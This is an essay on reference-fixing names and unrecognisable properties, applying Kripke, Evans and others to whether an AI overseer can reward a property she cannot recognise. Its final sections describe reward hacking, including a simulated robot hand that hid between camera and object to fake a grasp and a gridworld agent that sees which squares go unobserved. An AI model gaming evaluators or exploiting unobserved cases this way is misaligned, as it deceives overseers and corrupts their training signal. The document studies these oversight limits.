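# Naming a property an overseer cannot recognise, and why the name may give no training signal

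## Referring to a property, grasping it and recognising it

Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. "Socrates" refers to a philosopher, and "gold" refers to a metal. Speakers often refer to things they know little about. A person can talk about gold for years and still mistake iron pyrite for it. Philosophers of language have studied how people can use a word without knowing much about what it refers to, mostly with names of people and planets and with words such as "water" and "heat".

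The gap also matters when people train AI systems. Trainers have to judge what a system does, but a sufficiently capable system may sort cases by a distinction that they do not draw and perhaps could not learn. They can still name it "whatever distinction this system is tracking". If that name stands for a real property, the trainers can talk about the property and write it into their rules, but may still be unable to tell which cases have it. It is a further question whether they can reward a system for following it, or notice when the system has begun to follow something else.

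### Fixing a reference and giving a meaning

The standard account of how a description attaches a word to a thing comes from three lectures that the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave at Princeton in January 1970. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) distinguished two ways a description can define a word. It can give the word's meaning, which makes the word and the description synonyms, or it can only fix the word's reference. When it only fixes the reference, the speaker uses the description to single something out, and from then on the word stands for that thing, even when the speaker is discussing situations where the description would not have fitted it.

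Kripke's main example is the metre. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time. S might not have been one metre long then, since it would have been longer if someone had heated it. If "one metre" were a synonym for "the length of S at that time", this would be a contradiction. Kripke's explanation is that "one metre" is a rigid designator, an expression that designates the same thing in every possible situation, while "the length of S at that time" designates a greater length in a situation where the stick is hotter. The person who made the stipulation knows without measuring that S is one metre long, since that is how he introduced the word, although the stick could easily have had another length.

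Neptune is closer to the present subject. Astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets. Kripke observes that if the French astronomer Leverrier named it when he could not see it even through a telescope, he fixed the reference of "Neptune" by the description "the planet that causes these disturbances". He could then be certain that if a planet caused the disturbances, it was Neptune, but he learned nothing about its colour or moons by naming it. He could also consistently believe that a collision a million years earlier might have sent Neptune elsewhere and left the other orbits undisturbed.

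A description that works in this way is a reference-fixing description. It settles what a new word stands for without giving anyone an understanding of that thing. Devitt (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Reference*, notes that if descriptions only fix the reference of names, they no longer explain what names mean, and how a name's meaning relates to its referent becomes a pressing problem.

Kripke extended the account from names to words for kinds and properties. People first identified heat by a sensation, and "heat" stands for whatever produces that sensation, which physicists later found to be the motion of molecules. The word never meant "whatever gives people this feeling", because there could have been heat in a world where nobody felt it. He treats "yellow" the same way. It stands for the property of objects that normally causes people to see them as yellow, and lemons would have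 had that property even if everyone had been blind. It is up to physicists to identify the property in more basic terms. In both examples a speaker picks out a property by its effect on an observer. The observer is usually the speaker, but the method would work just as well if the observer were someone else.

Such naming can fail. On Kripke's account, speakers use "gold" to name the kind of stuff that almost all the items in some sample belong to, so a few lumps of fool's gold in the sample do no harm. If the sample turns out to contain no single kind, speakers may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they may drop the word. Similarly, an AI system that sorts cases might be following a jumble of unrelated cues, and then "the distinction it is tracking" would not refer to any definite property. The risk at issue here is different, because it remains even when the naming succeeds.

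### Three abilities that come apart

Besides referring to a property, a person may grasp it or recognise it. Someone grasps a property if they have a concept of it and so can reason about what having it involves. They have a recognitional capacity for it if they can tell, from what they can observe, whether a given case has it. Most people have all three abilities for everyday properties such as being wet or being square, so it is easy to treat the abilities as one.

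Reference can do without grasp. A patient hears from her doctor that her ferritin is low, and at home she asks whether spinach would raise it. Her question is about ferritin, though she could not say whether ferritin is a vitamin, a protein or a unit of measurement. Philosophers call this reference borrowing. As Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, sets out the usual view, the borrower must intend, on picking the word up, to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. She need not be able to identify that thing, and she may even forget who gave her the word. (Hilary Putnam made much of such cases, while Gareth Evans held that some kinds of thought about an object do require an ability to pick it out.)

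A person can grasp a property without being able to recognise it. In formal logic, a valid proof is a list of lines in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Anyone who has taken a logic course fully understands this definition and can check a twenty-line proof. But a computer that checked a billion lines a second would need about 30 trillion years to check a purported proof with 10³⁰ lines. A logician knows what it would be for that proof to be valid, and can say what would follow if it were, but neither she nor anyone else can find out whether it is valid by checking it. She can recognise validity in short proofs but not in very long ones, even though she applies the same concept of validity to both.

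A person can also recognise a property without much grasp of it. A child who has learned that acids turn litmus paper red can sort a row of liquids fairly well with no notion of what an acid is. Kripke describes a similar case, in which someone detects heat with an instrument but cannot feel it. He suggests we might want to say that this person's concept of heat differs from ours, even though the word has the same referent. He is also inclined to think that a blind man who uses the word "light" refers to the same phenomenon as sighted people, but has lost a great deal, perhaps enough to count as having a different concept. Kripke warns that he is using "concept" non-technically, and the line between having the same concept and having a different one is not sharp. A blind physicist may know far more about light than most people who can see it. Grasp comes in degrees, and a person can have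 a good deal of theoretical understanding while lacking the part that comes from perception.

### Overseers and training signals

Training an AI system is, in outline, repeated correction. The system produces an output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code, and someone or something scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with another case.

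The overseer is the person, team or process that judges the system's outputs and decides what training rewards. It may be a group of paid raters, an engineer with automatic tests, or a grading program. The training signal consists of the labels, rewards or rankings that change the system's behaviour during training. A label might mark an email as spam, a reward might be a score of 0.8 for an answer, and a ranking might put one summary above another. All of these apply to particular cases. The overseer's hopes and intentions affect training only by affecting these verdicts, so naming a property may provide no training signal if it doesn't change them.

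Recognition matters more to an overseer than to most speakers. A patient who has picked up the word "ferritin" can leave the testing to a laboratory, but an overseer who wants to reward a property needs some way to get verdicts that depend on it, whether from her own observation, an instrument or a helper.

### The colour-blind buyer

A simple case can be modelled on a thought experiment in Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), about a man called Fred who has better colour vision than anyone else on record. Fred sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two roughly equal groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them into exactly the same groups again. He has made up two words for the difference, "red₁" and "red₂", and has tried to teach it to his friends without success. Investigators find that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths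 within what other people see simply as red. Jackson concludes that Fred sees at least one more colour than the rest of us, and that we stand to Fred as a red-green colour-blind person stands to us.

Jackson used the story to argue that complete physical information about Fred would still leave out what Fred's experience is like. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but this report does not depend on it, because the property of interest belongs to the tomatoes and would pose the same practical difficulty whether or not the conclusion is true.

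Suppose, in a variant of Jackson's story, that a red-green colour-blind fruit buyer watches a sorter with ordinary vision put red tomatoes in a tray on the left and green ones in a tray on the right. The tomatoes are alike in size, weight and firmness, and the two trays look the same to the buyer. He uses the test Jackson describes, putting a small mark under each tomato, mixing them up and asking the sorter to begin again. The sorter puts the same tomatoes on the left. The buyer now has good evidence that the sorter is responding to something in the fruit. He calls the property by which this sorter separates the two trays "K", so the tomatoes on the left have K and those on the right lack it.

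"K" names a colour difference that the buyer cannot see. Its reference is fixed, so the sorter can be wrong about K, which limits how far the buyer can rely on the sorter. This would not be possible if "K" meant "goes in the left tray when this sorter is working". A sorter who is tired, bribed or working in bad light might put a green tomato on the left, and that tomato would still lack K. The buyer knows from his own stipulation that K is what the sorter was going by in the original sorting, much as Leverrier knew that Neptune was what disturbed the orbits, but he cannot tell from the stipulation whether the next tomato has K.

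In the AI counterpart, an overseer takes the buyer's place and an advanced system takes the sorter's. The system divides a few thousand machine designs into two groups, and divides them the same way after someone shuffles and renames the files. No human draws the same distinction. The overseer says "call K whatever distinction this system is tracking", and we suppose that "K" then refers to the property the system is tracking.

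The overseer is worse off than the buyer. The buyer has neighbours with normal eyesight, and he can learn about wavelengths from a textbook on colour and so grasp much of what K is, even though he cannot see it. The overseer has no such neighbours or textbook. She cannot recognise the property, and she may not grasp it either.

A real property beyond all human concepts would be a more convincing example than the tomatoes, but nobody can give one. To do so, a writer would have to say what the property is, and would therefore already have the concept. McGinn faces the same obstacle in *Interrogative Closure* with questions that human beings cannot properly frame. To give an example, we would have to grasp a formulation that by hypothesis we cannot grasp, and we would not notice that we were unable to frame the question.

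A writer can describe a weaker observer and let the reader see what that observer misses. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, McGinn uses the example of a monkey, whose mind cannot grasp the property of being an electron. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. He distinguishes this from perceptual closure, the inability to perceive a property. Human beings cannot see most of the electromagnetic spectrum, for example, but have formed concepts of it anyway. The buyer is perceptually closed to K, whereas the overseer may be cognitively closed to the property she cannot recognise.

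McGinn then applies the idea to people. He argues that some natural property of the brain, which he calls "P", explains consciousness, and that P is real even though human minds are closed to it. Whether or not he is right about consciousness, he uses a description, as the buyer did, to name something that he believes neither he nor his readers can grasp. His argument makes sense only if a name can refer to such a property.

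Whether any truths are beyond human thought is disputed, and *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber, 2018) discusses the question at length. In an earlier post on the Blog of the APA, *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (2017), Hofweber describes limited thinkers. The facts they cannot represent are completely hidden from them, so all their ignorance seems ordinary to them. He suggests that we may be like them. The overseer is in a slightly better position. She has the two groups of designs in front of her, and the system repeats its division, which is a sign that she is missing something.

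Examples with weaker observers have a drawback. The reader can see the tomatoes, and so can tell at once when the buyer has made a mistake. In the AI case no human can do this, so any method that implicitly depends on someone with normal vision checking the buyer's choices will not work there.

The buyer can use "K" in sentences that are true or false, such as "most of yesterday's crate had K", and he can write "only tomatoes with K" into a contract with a grower. Suppose a new crate then arrives while the sorter is away. Granted that "K" refers, what can the buyer do with the word?

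## Whether reference requires an ability to recognise

The buyer has a word for the difference he would need to recognise to sort the new crate, but he still cannot sort it. Many philosophers would find this unremarkable, because they hold that speakers can refer to things and think about them without being able to pick them out. Others hold that the buyer can use "K" to talk about the property but does not yet have any thoughts about it. If they are right, an overseer who names an unfamiliar property may have no thoughts about it, as well as being unable to recognise it.

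### Elms and beeches

The best-known example supporting the permissive view comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said he could not tell an elm from a beech. Lecture notes by deRosset set out the argument. Putnam's word "elm" applies to all elms and his word "beech" to all beeches, yet his concept of an elm is the same as his concept of a beech. A speaker's concept therefore does not determine what his word applies to.

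Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, explained this by a division of linguistic labour. A person can learn the meaning of a word without learning how to recognise the things it applies to, because some speakers know how and the rest cooperate with them. The patient who leaves her ferritin test to a laboratory depends on the same arrangement.

Putnam refers to elms without recognising them, but he relies on people who do, such as foresters. The overseer does not need such people to refer to K, because she coined "K" with a description, as Leverrier coined "Neptune", and a description can pick out something that nobody in her community recognises. No human can recognise K, so if she did have to borrow the word from an expert, the expert would have to be the AI system, and it is unclear whether Putnam's cooperation among speakers includes AI systems.

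### Naming what one cannot present

Hofweber addresses how far this method reaches when he asks what it would take for a truth to be beyond human beings in principle. He proposes an incommunicability test, on which a truth is beyond us if a creature that could represent it and had mastered our language still could not communicate it to us, however hard it tried.

An inability to refer to some distant object does not pass this test, because an alien who can refer to the object could tell us its name, and we could use that name just as we use "Socrates". The same seems to be true of properties. The aliens could teach us one of their predicates, say "wallereanesfsa" (Hofweber's invented word), and we could then say that a thing is wallereanesfsa. He suggests that this might be enough to represent the property even if we did not understand what we were representing.

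Hofweber lets the aliens give us names for ordinary objects but not for propositions or facts. Propositions are things too, so without this restriction the aliens could name every truth for us, and we could say of each that it is true. In that sense nothing would be beyond us, but Hofweber thinks this would be too shallow a victory. His subject is the limits of representation, but naming propositions also shows how little a name helps with sorting. Suppose someone gives the buyer the name "p₁" for the proposition that the first tomato in the crate has K, "p₂" for the same proposition about the next tomato, and so on. The buyer can now state every fact about which tomatoes have K by saying "p₁ is true" or "p₂ is false", but he has no idea which of these sentences to assert.

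Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, calls the borrowing of alien words "piggybacking" and defends it against the philosopher Matti Eklund. Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) concerns features of reality that only a language built quite differently from ours could present. In Richardson's version of the story, angels use the word "flurg", and a human stipulates that "F" refers to whatever the angels refer to with it. Eklund can accept that "F" refers, but he objects that the human still does not represent the thing as the angels do, because she has described it without presenting it.

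Eklund uses "present" to mean representing something in a form that matches its structure. If we let the letter "A" mean the same as "Socrates is wise", both are true in the same circumstances, but only the longer expression shows an object having a property. Richardson answers that "A" could show this too if we let its crossbar stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise, so the difference does not lie in the symbols themselves. If a mapping pairs the parts of an alien expression with the parts of one of ours and preserves the way they combine, our expression can show whatever theirs does. He suggests that we could stipulate that "F" shares the relevant aspects of the alien word's logical form. He concedes that such stipulations may be impossible in practice, and defends them only as possible in principle.

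On Richardson's account, the human would still lack a kind of understanding. A person understands an utterance indirectly if she knows that it means such and such, and directly if, on hearing it, she simply believes or entertains what it means. Richardson thinks humans could understand an alien language indirectly but probably not directly.

This describes the overseer better than Eklund's distinction does. "Design 12 has K" has the form of an object having a property, so if K is a property, her sentence presents that structure just as "Socrates is wise" does. But she understands the sentence only indirectly. She can tell only that it means design 12 has the property the system was tracking. Even direct understanding might not let her sort designs by whether they have K, just as it does not let the logician check an enormous proof.

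### Knowing which thing one is thinking about

The strict view owes most to Gareth Evans's book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans defended what he called Russell's Principle, after Bertrand Russell, which states that a person can think about an object only if she knows which object it is. He took this to mean that she can distinguish it from all other things. He counted it as sufficient that she can perceive the object now, would recognise it if someone presented it to her, or knows facts that distinguish it (quoted in Grush 2018, *Understanding Evans*). A person who cannot recognise an object may therefore still meet the Principle in another way.

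Evans argued against what he called the photograph model, on which a thought is about whatever caused it in the right way, just as a photograph is of whatever stood in front of the camera. *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (Sainsbury, 2025) discusses one of his test cases, in which a man once saw two indistinguishable steel balls and now remembers only one of them. According to the photograph model, he is thinking about the ball that his memory comes from. Evans denied this because the man knows nothing that sets that ball apart from the other. Evans assumed that it would not occur to the man to single it out as the source of his memory.

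The Principle applies to thoughts, not words. As Grush emphasises, Evans accepted that the causal history of a name can settle whom a speaker refers to, even if the speaker cannot think about that person. Someone who repeats a sentence in a language she does not know may utter a name that refers to a particular man, but this does not give her a belief about him. So Evans does not hold that a speaker must be able to recognise something to refer to it. He and his opponents disagree about whether referring to something is enough to make the speaker able to think about it.

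Russell's Principle concerns objects, so applying it to a property such as K takes a further step, and Evans's Generality Constraint offers one. In the *Introduction* to a collection on Evans, Grush explains the constraint as a condition on having a genuine thought. A person can think that *a* is F only if she can also think that *a* is G, for any other concept G she has, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* she can think about. The overseer can write "design 13 has K" and "no bridge has K". But Evans wanted such sentences to draw on an ability to think of something as being F, and a follower of Evans could reply that the overseer has shown only that she can move a word from one sentence to another.

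### Julius

"K" is not much like an ordinary name, and Evans put names of its type in a separate class, which he called descriptive names. His example was "Julius", which he stipulated was to refer to whoever invented the zip. As Chrisley explains in *Singular Terms and Reference*, Evans held that "Julius" is a genuine referring expression because, as with "John", one can state what it contributes to the truth of a sentence using only the relation of reference. The rule is that "Julius" refers to a person if and only if that person, and nobody else, invented the zip.

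According to Evans, if an ordinary name such as "John" turns out to stand for nobody, "John was rich" expresses no thought. But if "Julius" is introduced as a name for whoever invented the zip, "Julius was rich" makes sense even if a committee invented it and there was no Julius. Understanding "Julius" requires knowing that description, whereas a person can understand an ordinary name without thinking of its bearer in any particular way. Grush's *Introduction* gives "Jack the Ripper" as one of the rare examples of a descriptive name in actual use.

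Chrisley argues that Evans is inconsistent in grouping descriptive names with ordinary names as referring expressions but treating the two differently when a name turns out to be empty. He objects that Evans makes the existence of a name's sense depend on whether a theorist can state a suitable rule for it, when the sense should not depend on what anyone can state. Whoever is right, "K" behaves as Evans said "Julius" does. Only someone who knows about the original sorting understands "K", and "design 12 has K" would still have made sense to her if the system turned out to have been following a jumble of cues.

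Evans's readers differ over whether someone who uses a descriptive name meets Russell's Principle. According to Grush, one way to meet it is to think of an object as the only thing that fits some description. Sainsbury says Evans held that using a descriptive name is not a way of meeting it. Knowing a description might not be enough, on Sainsbury's account, because one can know that exactly one thing fits it without knowing which thing that is. If a description is enough, the overseer can think about K even by Evans's standard. Otherwise, she can think about the system and the designs, but not about the property that "K" stands for.

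### An argument against the strict view

Sainsbury argues that Evans requires too much of someone thinking about an object. He objects to Evans's "fundamental level of thought", at which a person thinks of an object by what makes it the object it is. For example, she thinks of the number 3 as the third number in the series, or of a statue as the statue at a certain place and time. She may also think of the statue simply as "this", provided she knows what it would be for "this is the statue at that place and time" to be true. Sainsbury suspects that this is circular, because she could not have this knowledge unless she already understood "this", so the knowledge cannot explain how she came to be thinking about the statue.

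Sainsbury also tests Evans's view on ordinary speakers. A lecturer tells students who have never heard of David Hume that Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher, and they can now use the name. Evans must say that some of them may be able to refer to Hume in their essays without being able to think about him. Sainsbury doubts that anyone could sort the essays into those that express thoughts about Hume and those that merely refer to him, and he concludes that there is no such difference. He adds that a student who uses the name intending to refer to Hume is thinking about Hume in forming that intention.

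Sainsbury takes another example from Kripke. A speaker knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, which is true of many people. Sainsbury imagines the speaker adding that if Feynman were the person standing in front of him, he would ask to attend some of his lectures. The speaker evidently knows what it would be for Feynman to be the person in front of him. If Russell's Principle requires only this, almost any speaker can meet it, and Sainsbury cannot think of a plausible argument for requiring more. The overseer could similarly say, "If K were the property of weighing less than a kilogram, I would buy a pair of scales."

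Sainsbury's argument is persuasive about names that people pick up in conversation. He accepts that a person can sometimes say something she cannot think, as when a bilingual friend teaches her when to utter a sentence in a language she does not understand. He claims only that learning a name in the usual way is different. The overseer did not learn "K" in the usual way, because she coined it, and his examples don't settle whether she is more like the student or the person taught by the bilingual friend. Sainsbury also thinks that giving up the fundamental level of thought would change remarkably little in the rest of Evans's book.

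Sainsbury leaves in place a more important distinction, between thinking about a thing and knowing facts about it. In another of his examples, a detective learns that a murdered woman's husband is called Harry. Harry may be the murderer, but the detective cannot find this out just by thinking about him. Sainsbury contrasts descriptions with perception, which can make an object stand out. A moth on a tree trunk is invisible against the bark until it moves or the light shifts. The overseer, however, can look from one group of designs to the other all day without seeing any difference.

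### Contents that humans may not share

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2024) apply these questions to AI in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They use "content" for what a system's output represents, and "alien content" for content that no human expression has. They imagine a community in which lifespans are falling for no known reason. Investigators feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, traffic data and much else. The system identifies one factor as crucial and lists several instances of it, including some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case investigators would struggle to say even what kind of thing they were looking for.

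In this example the investigators at least know that the system is sorting things into categories. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn the category from examples, or find a similar concept of their own. They call the use of a corresponding human content "bridging". Bridging would help the overseer only if she had some reason to believe the match was good, and she cannot compare her concept directly with a property she does not recognise. Other systems might be even harder to follow, such as the map-making system Cappelen and Dever describe, which keeps revising its own methods until its maps no longer resemble anything we could read as a map.

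People could also try to adopt the alien content as their own, which Cappelen and Dever call "integration". They describe two ways to do this with an invented word, "gloobish", which correspond to Kripke's distinction between giving a word's meaning and fixing its reference. In semantic deference, the word's meaning includes a mention of the system, so calling a thing gloobish is saying that it has whatever feature the system detects when it flashes a red light. In metasemantic deference, the speaker defers to the system only to settle what the word refers to, so if the system is picking out a property P, "gloobish" means P.

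Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference because semantic deference is too easy. Someone who knew no Greek could use semantic deference to stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever some line of Homer's Greek means, but she would gain nothing that she could not get by quoting the line. They doubt that metasemantic deference is so easy to achieve. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their greater knowledge of the subject, and an AI system may not be a suitable object of respect or have knowledge as we understand it. Even if deference gives words their meanings among humans, it may not transfer meanings from an alien language to ours.

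Even if these worries have answers, the speaker may not get what she wanted. Suppose the deference works, so that "gloobish" means P and nothing else when she says it. She still has to decide whether the thing in front of her is gloobish, and the word's new meaning doesn't help her do that. The easier definition at least mentions a light she can watch, but she could watch it whichever kind of deference she chose. Whether the overseer should let a system's verdicts replace her own is a separate question.

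Cappelen and Dever also discuss the reverse difficulty. A rule that no AI system may injure a human being presupposes that the system has a concept of injury or harm, which a system with alien contents may lack. They suggest looking for an alien concept that facts about human flourishing help to determine. People looking for one at least know what harm is and can recognise many instances of it. The overseer who wants to reward K has to start from the system's concept, and has much less of her own to compare it with.

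### Whether the practical gap is the same

Suppose the permissive philosophers are right, and one sentence of stipulation is enough for the overseer to refer to K and think about it. She should not expect much more from that sentence. Imagine two overseers whose systems track different properties, K₁ and K₂, which coincide on every design the overseers have seen. They make the same stipulation in the same words but refer to different properties, much as Putnam uses "elm" and "beech" to refer to different trees although he has the same concept of both. Now a design arrives that has K₁ but not K₂. Neither overseer has information that the other lacks, so if they judge the design by the same method, they will reach the same verdict, and one of them will be wrong.

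Suppose the strict philosophers are right that a description is not enough for thought. The overseer can still write "reward designs that have K" in a rulebook, and the rule will be about K, but she will be like someone reading aloud a sentence in a language she does not know. If Sainsbury is right that intending something about an object is a way of thinking about it, the overseer does not intend that training should reward K, though she may well intend that it should reward whatever the system was tracking. Being unable to think about K would not make her any worse at sorting designs, because she could not sort them on the permissive view either. Her verdicts therefore could not show which theory of thought was true.

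The best reason to doubt that the gap is the same on both views is that only the permissive view would leave the overseer a way of learning to recognise K. On that view she can think about the property, so she can form hypotheses about it and may work her way towards a test. Astronomers did this with Neptune when they calculated from the disturbances where to point a telescope. On the strict view she merely utters a word, so she has no hypotheses about K to pursue.

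But a strict philosopher can still grant the overseer the thoughts that this research requires. Even if a historian has no thoughts about Julius by Evans's standard, she can wonder who invented the zip and look through the patents. Likewise, the overseer can wonder what distinction the system was tracking. She can compare the designs in the two groups, or alter a design and see whether the system moves it to the other group. She can do this even if she has no thoughts about K by Evans's standard, so the doubt does not show that the strict view would limit her research.

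Her prospects depend more on the description she started from. "The planet that causes these disturbances" connects Neptune with measurements astronomers had already made and, through the laws of gravity, with a position in the sky. "Whoever invented the zip" connects Julius with records anyone can read. "Whatever distinction this system is tracking" connects K only with the system and the cases it has sorted, and she sees no relevant difference between those cases. The buyer's description has the same defect, because it connects K with a sorter who has gone home and gives the buyer nothing to look for in the crate.

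## What a training signal has to depend on

Suppose the buyer hires an apprentice and tries to teach her to sort by K. She has normal colour vision and could easily do the job. He offers her a tip for every tomato she sorts correctly, but he can't see which tomatoes have K, so he doesn't know when to pay. Telling her that the tips are for K doesn't help, because she has never heard the word and can learn what he wants only from the pattern of tips.

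An overseer who wants to train a system to follow K faces the same difficulty, which comes from three premises:

1. The overseer's process computes each reward from what it observes about the case.
2. The name "K" is the same in every case, so it does not separate the cases that have K from those that lack it.
3. The description that fixed the reference of "K" may not provide any procedure for sorting cases.

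If an overseer cannot recognise the property K, and nothing else she observes helps her identify the cases that have it, the rewards will carry no information about which cases those are, even though "K" refers to a real property.

The premise about observation is almost trivially true if "observes" covers every input to the process, such as a rater's impression of an answer, a thermometer reading or a colleague's opinion. A person or program turns these inputs into a number, so a fact that affects none of them cannot affect the number. A rater's mood or a coin toss may also change the number, but that variation is unrelated to K.

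The overseer can make the name one of the inputs by writing "Give a high score if the design has K" at the top of every grading form. Because the words are the same on every form, something else must explain why design 12 scores higher than design 13. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) gives a formal counterpart in which a critic replaces each report with an annotation. In one example, the reports hold one bit of information about the task, enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the critic replaces every report with the same annotation, all of that information is lost.

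Some descriptions do come with a procedure, as Leverrier's did. The overseer can ask the system which group a design belongs in, but this procedure fails if the system she asks is the one she is training. Suppose she rewards it for sorting by K, and counts as K whatever distinction it is currently tracking. Then any sorting earns full marks, even one by file size, so the reward doesn't favour one sorting over another. She could instead consult a copy of the system saved when she coined the name. Her rewards would then vary from case to case, but the copy would be recognising the property for her.

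Training can do without a definition of a property much more easily than without an overseer who can recognise it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 such judgements, made in less than an hour, were enough. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula, which worked but produced a less elegant backflip. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to specify. The overseer can say in one sentence which property K is, but cannot recognise it.

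### How much information a reward can carry

Information theory makes the argument quantitative. The mutual information between two quantities, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is usually measured in bits, and is zero if the quantities are independent. If half of all tomatoes have K, learning whether a particular tomato has it removes one bit of uncertainty, and no observation of that tomato can contain more than one bit about K.

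Let K also stand for whether a case has the property, O for everything the overseer's process observes about the case, and R for the reward. If R depends on the case only through O, then

I(R; K) ≤ I(O; K).

By the data processing inequality, the reward cannot carry more information about K than the overseer's observations do. This holds however she processes them, whether by averaging them, running them through a program or thinking about them at length.

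Suppose the buyer's tomatoes come in equal numbers from two farms. On the northern farm 80 per cent of tomatoes have K, and on the southern farm 20 per cent do. Size, weight and firmness have no connection with K. If the buyer can observe only those three things, his observations contain zero bits about K, and so do his tips. If he can also see which farm a tomato came from, his observations contain about 0.28 bits about K, and his tips can carry no more than that, however he sets them.

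*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) applies the same inequality to digital assistants, which act on a record of what they have observed about their users. A better model may use more of the information in the record, but it cannot add any. The paper stresses that the inequality gives only an upper bound, and that an assistant's action can reflect the user's situation without helping the user. Similarly, a reward can carry information about a property without teaching what was intended. If the buyer somehow tipped the apprentice for exactly those tomatoes that lack K, his tips would carry a full bit about K but teach her the opposite of what he wanted.

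### Observable and latent variables

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent training with causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for decisions and diamonds for the quantity that training maximises. An arrow between two facts means that one influences the other. An arrow into a decision means that whoever makes the decision has that information when making it. Variables with arrows into a decision are observable at that decision, and all others are latent.

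Friedl and colleagues' main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements. When they ask about the temperature, they can compare the answer with the measurement and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When they ask whether the sun was shining, they have no measurement of sunshine to compare the answer with. The paper's diagram of the example has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, but no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The paper includes this restriction in its definition of a training strategy, which allows the training objective to take as input only variables that the developers observe.

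Their framework takes successful reference for granted. Every variable has its own name, and they assume that the developers and the system share a language in which each question refers unambiguously to one variable. The developers can therefore refer to the sunshine without any trouble, and the arrow is still missing. (The impossibility theorems of the title concern a further problem, which can arise even if every verdict during training is correct.)

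The missing arrow rules out only a direct dependence. Sunshine affects the temperature reading, and the reading can affect the reward, so the reward may still carry some information about sunshine, though the data processing inequality limits how much.

A latent variable can also become observable. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues would represent the telescope by adding an arrow into Galle's decision. The overseer would like to make K observable too, but she does not know what instrument to build.

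### Missing information and unreadable information

An overseer's rewards may fail to reflect a property because her observations lack the information or because she cannot interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give an example of the second case. A drone carries a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which bounces laser light off surfaces to measure distances and produces a set of points in space. Both feeds go directly to a human, who therefore has all the drone's data. But the human can't interpret the LiDAR points, while the drone may have learned to infer the shapes and distances of objects from them. The points are observable for both and the actual shapes are latent for both, but the drone can guess the shapes much better.

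If K is some fact about an object's shape, then in this example I(O; K) could be close to a full bit while I(R; K) is close to zero. The information is lost between the observations and the reward, so a second LiDAR feed would not help the human, who needs training or a program that turns the points into a picture. If the drone instead had only a camera and flew in thick fog, no program could recover shapes the camera had not captured.

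When the buyer looks at tomatoes, he lacks the information he needs because his eyes do not separate red from green. A printout of how much light each tomato reflects at each wavelength would give him that information, but he might not know which column to look at. The overseer is more like the buyer with the printout. The system sorts designs using only the design files, so if she has the same files, she has whatever information it uses, but she lacks a procedure for extracting it. When O stands for the files, then, the data processing inequality does not rule out a training signal that depends on K. If O stands for only what she takes in when she reads the files, the inequality can rule out such a signal, because O may then contain no information about K.

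Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that raters also miss information that is in front of them in ordinary training. In a common form of training, people compare two answers and a program infers from their choices how good each answer is. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats an even split as evidence that the two answers are about equally good ("hard because close"). Xing points out that raters may also split evenly when one answer is much better but the difference is hard to notice ("hard because hidden"), for instance because the worse answer is fluent and subtly misleading.

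In Xing's model, the log odds that a rater picks one answer over the other are η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in value the rater would find if she considered all the relevant information, β measures how much of that information she attends to, and η covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Labels alone do not generally reveal whether Δ or β is small. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows in proportion to 1/β², so cutting attention to a tenth requires a hundred times as many labels. If β is zero, the rater still produces labels, but no number of them is enough.

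Uneven attention can also make the signal misleading. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most raters choose correctly in every pairing. But they pay ten times as much attention to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C, and the standard method ranks B above A. Xing also found preference cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models. The cycles were too large to be sampling noise, and no single score per model could represent them. Uneven attention would explain the cycles, but differences in voters' tastes could also produce them.

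### The robot hand and the ghost squares

In the project that taught a robot to do backflips, OpenAI's researchers also tried to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, with evaluators judging its attempts from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not tell this from a real grasp, so the reward did not distinguish the two either. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

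They could do this because they knew what grasping was and could recognise it with a better view. Once they understood the problem, they knew what kind of cue to add. An overseer can't choose a better view of K this way, because she doesn't know what to look for.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) created a similar failure on purpose. It trained a system to move around a five-by-five grid with one "diamond" square and one "ghost" square in random positions. An episode ended when the system reached either square or had taken 32 steps. The system was supposed to go to the diamond and not the ghost. But each of the two squares was under oversight only with a certain probability, and if the system ended on a square without oversight, the reward function had no access to the square's type. The system could see everything, including which squares were under oversight.

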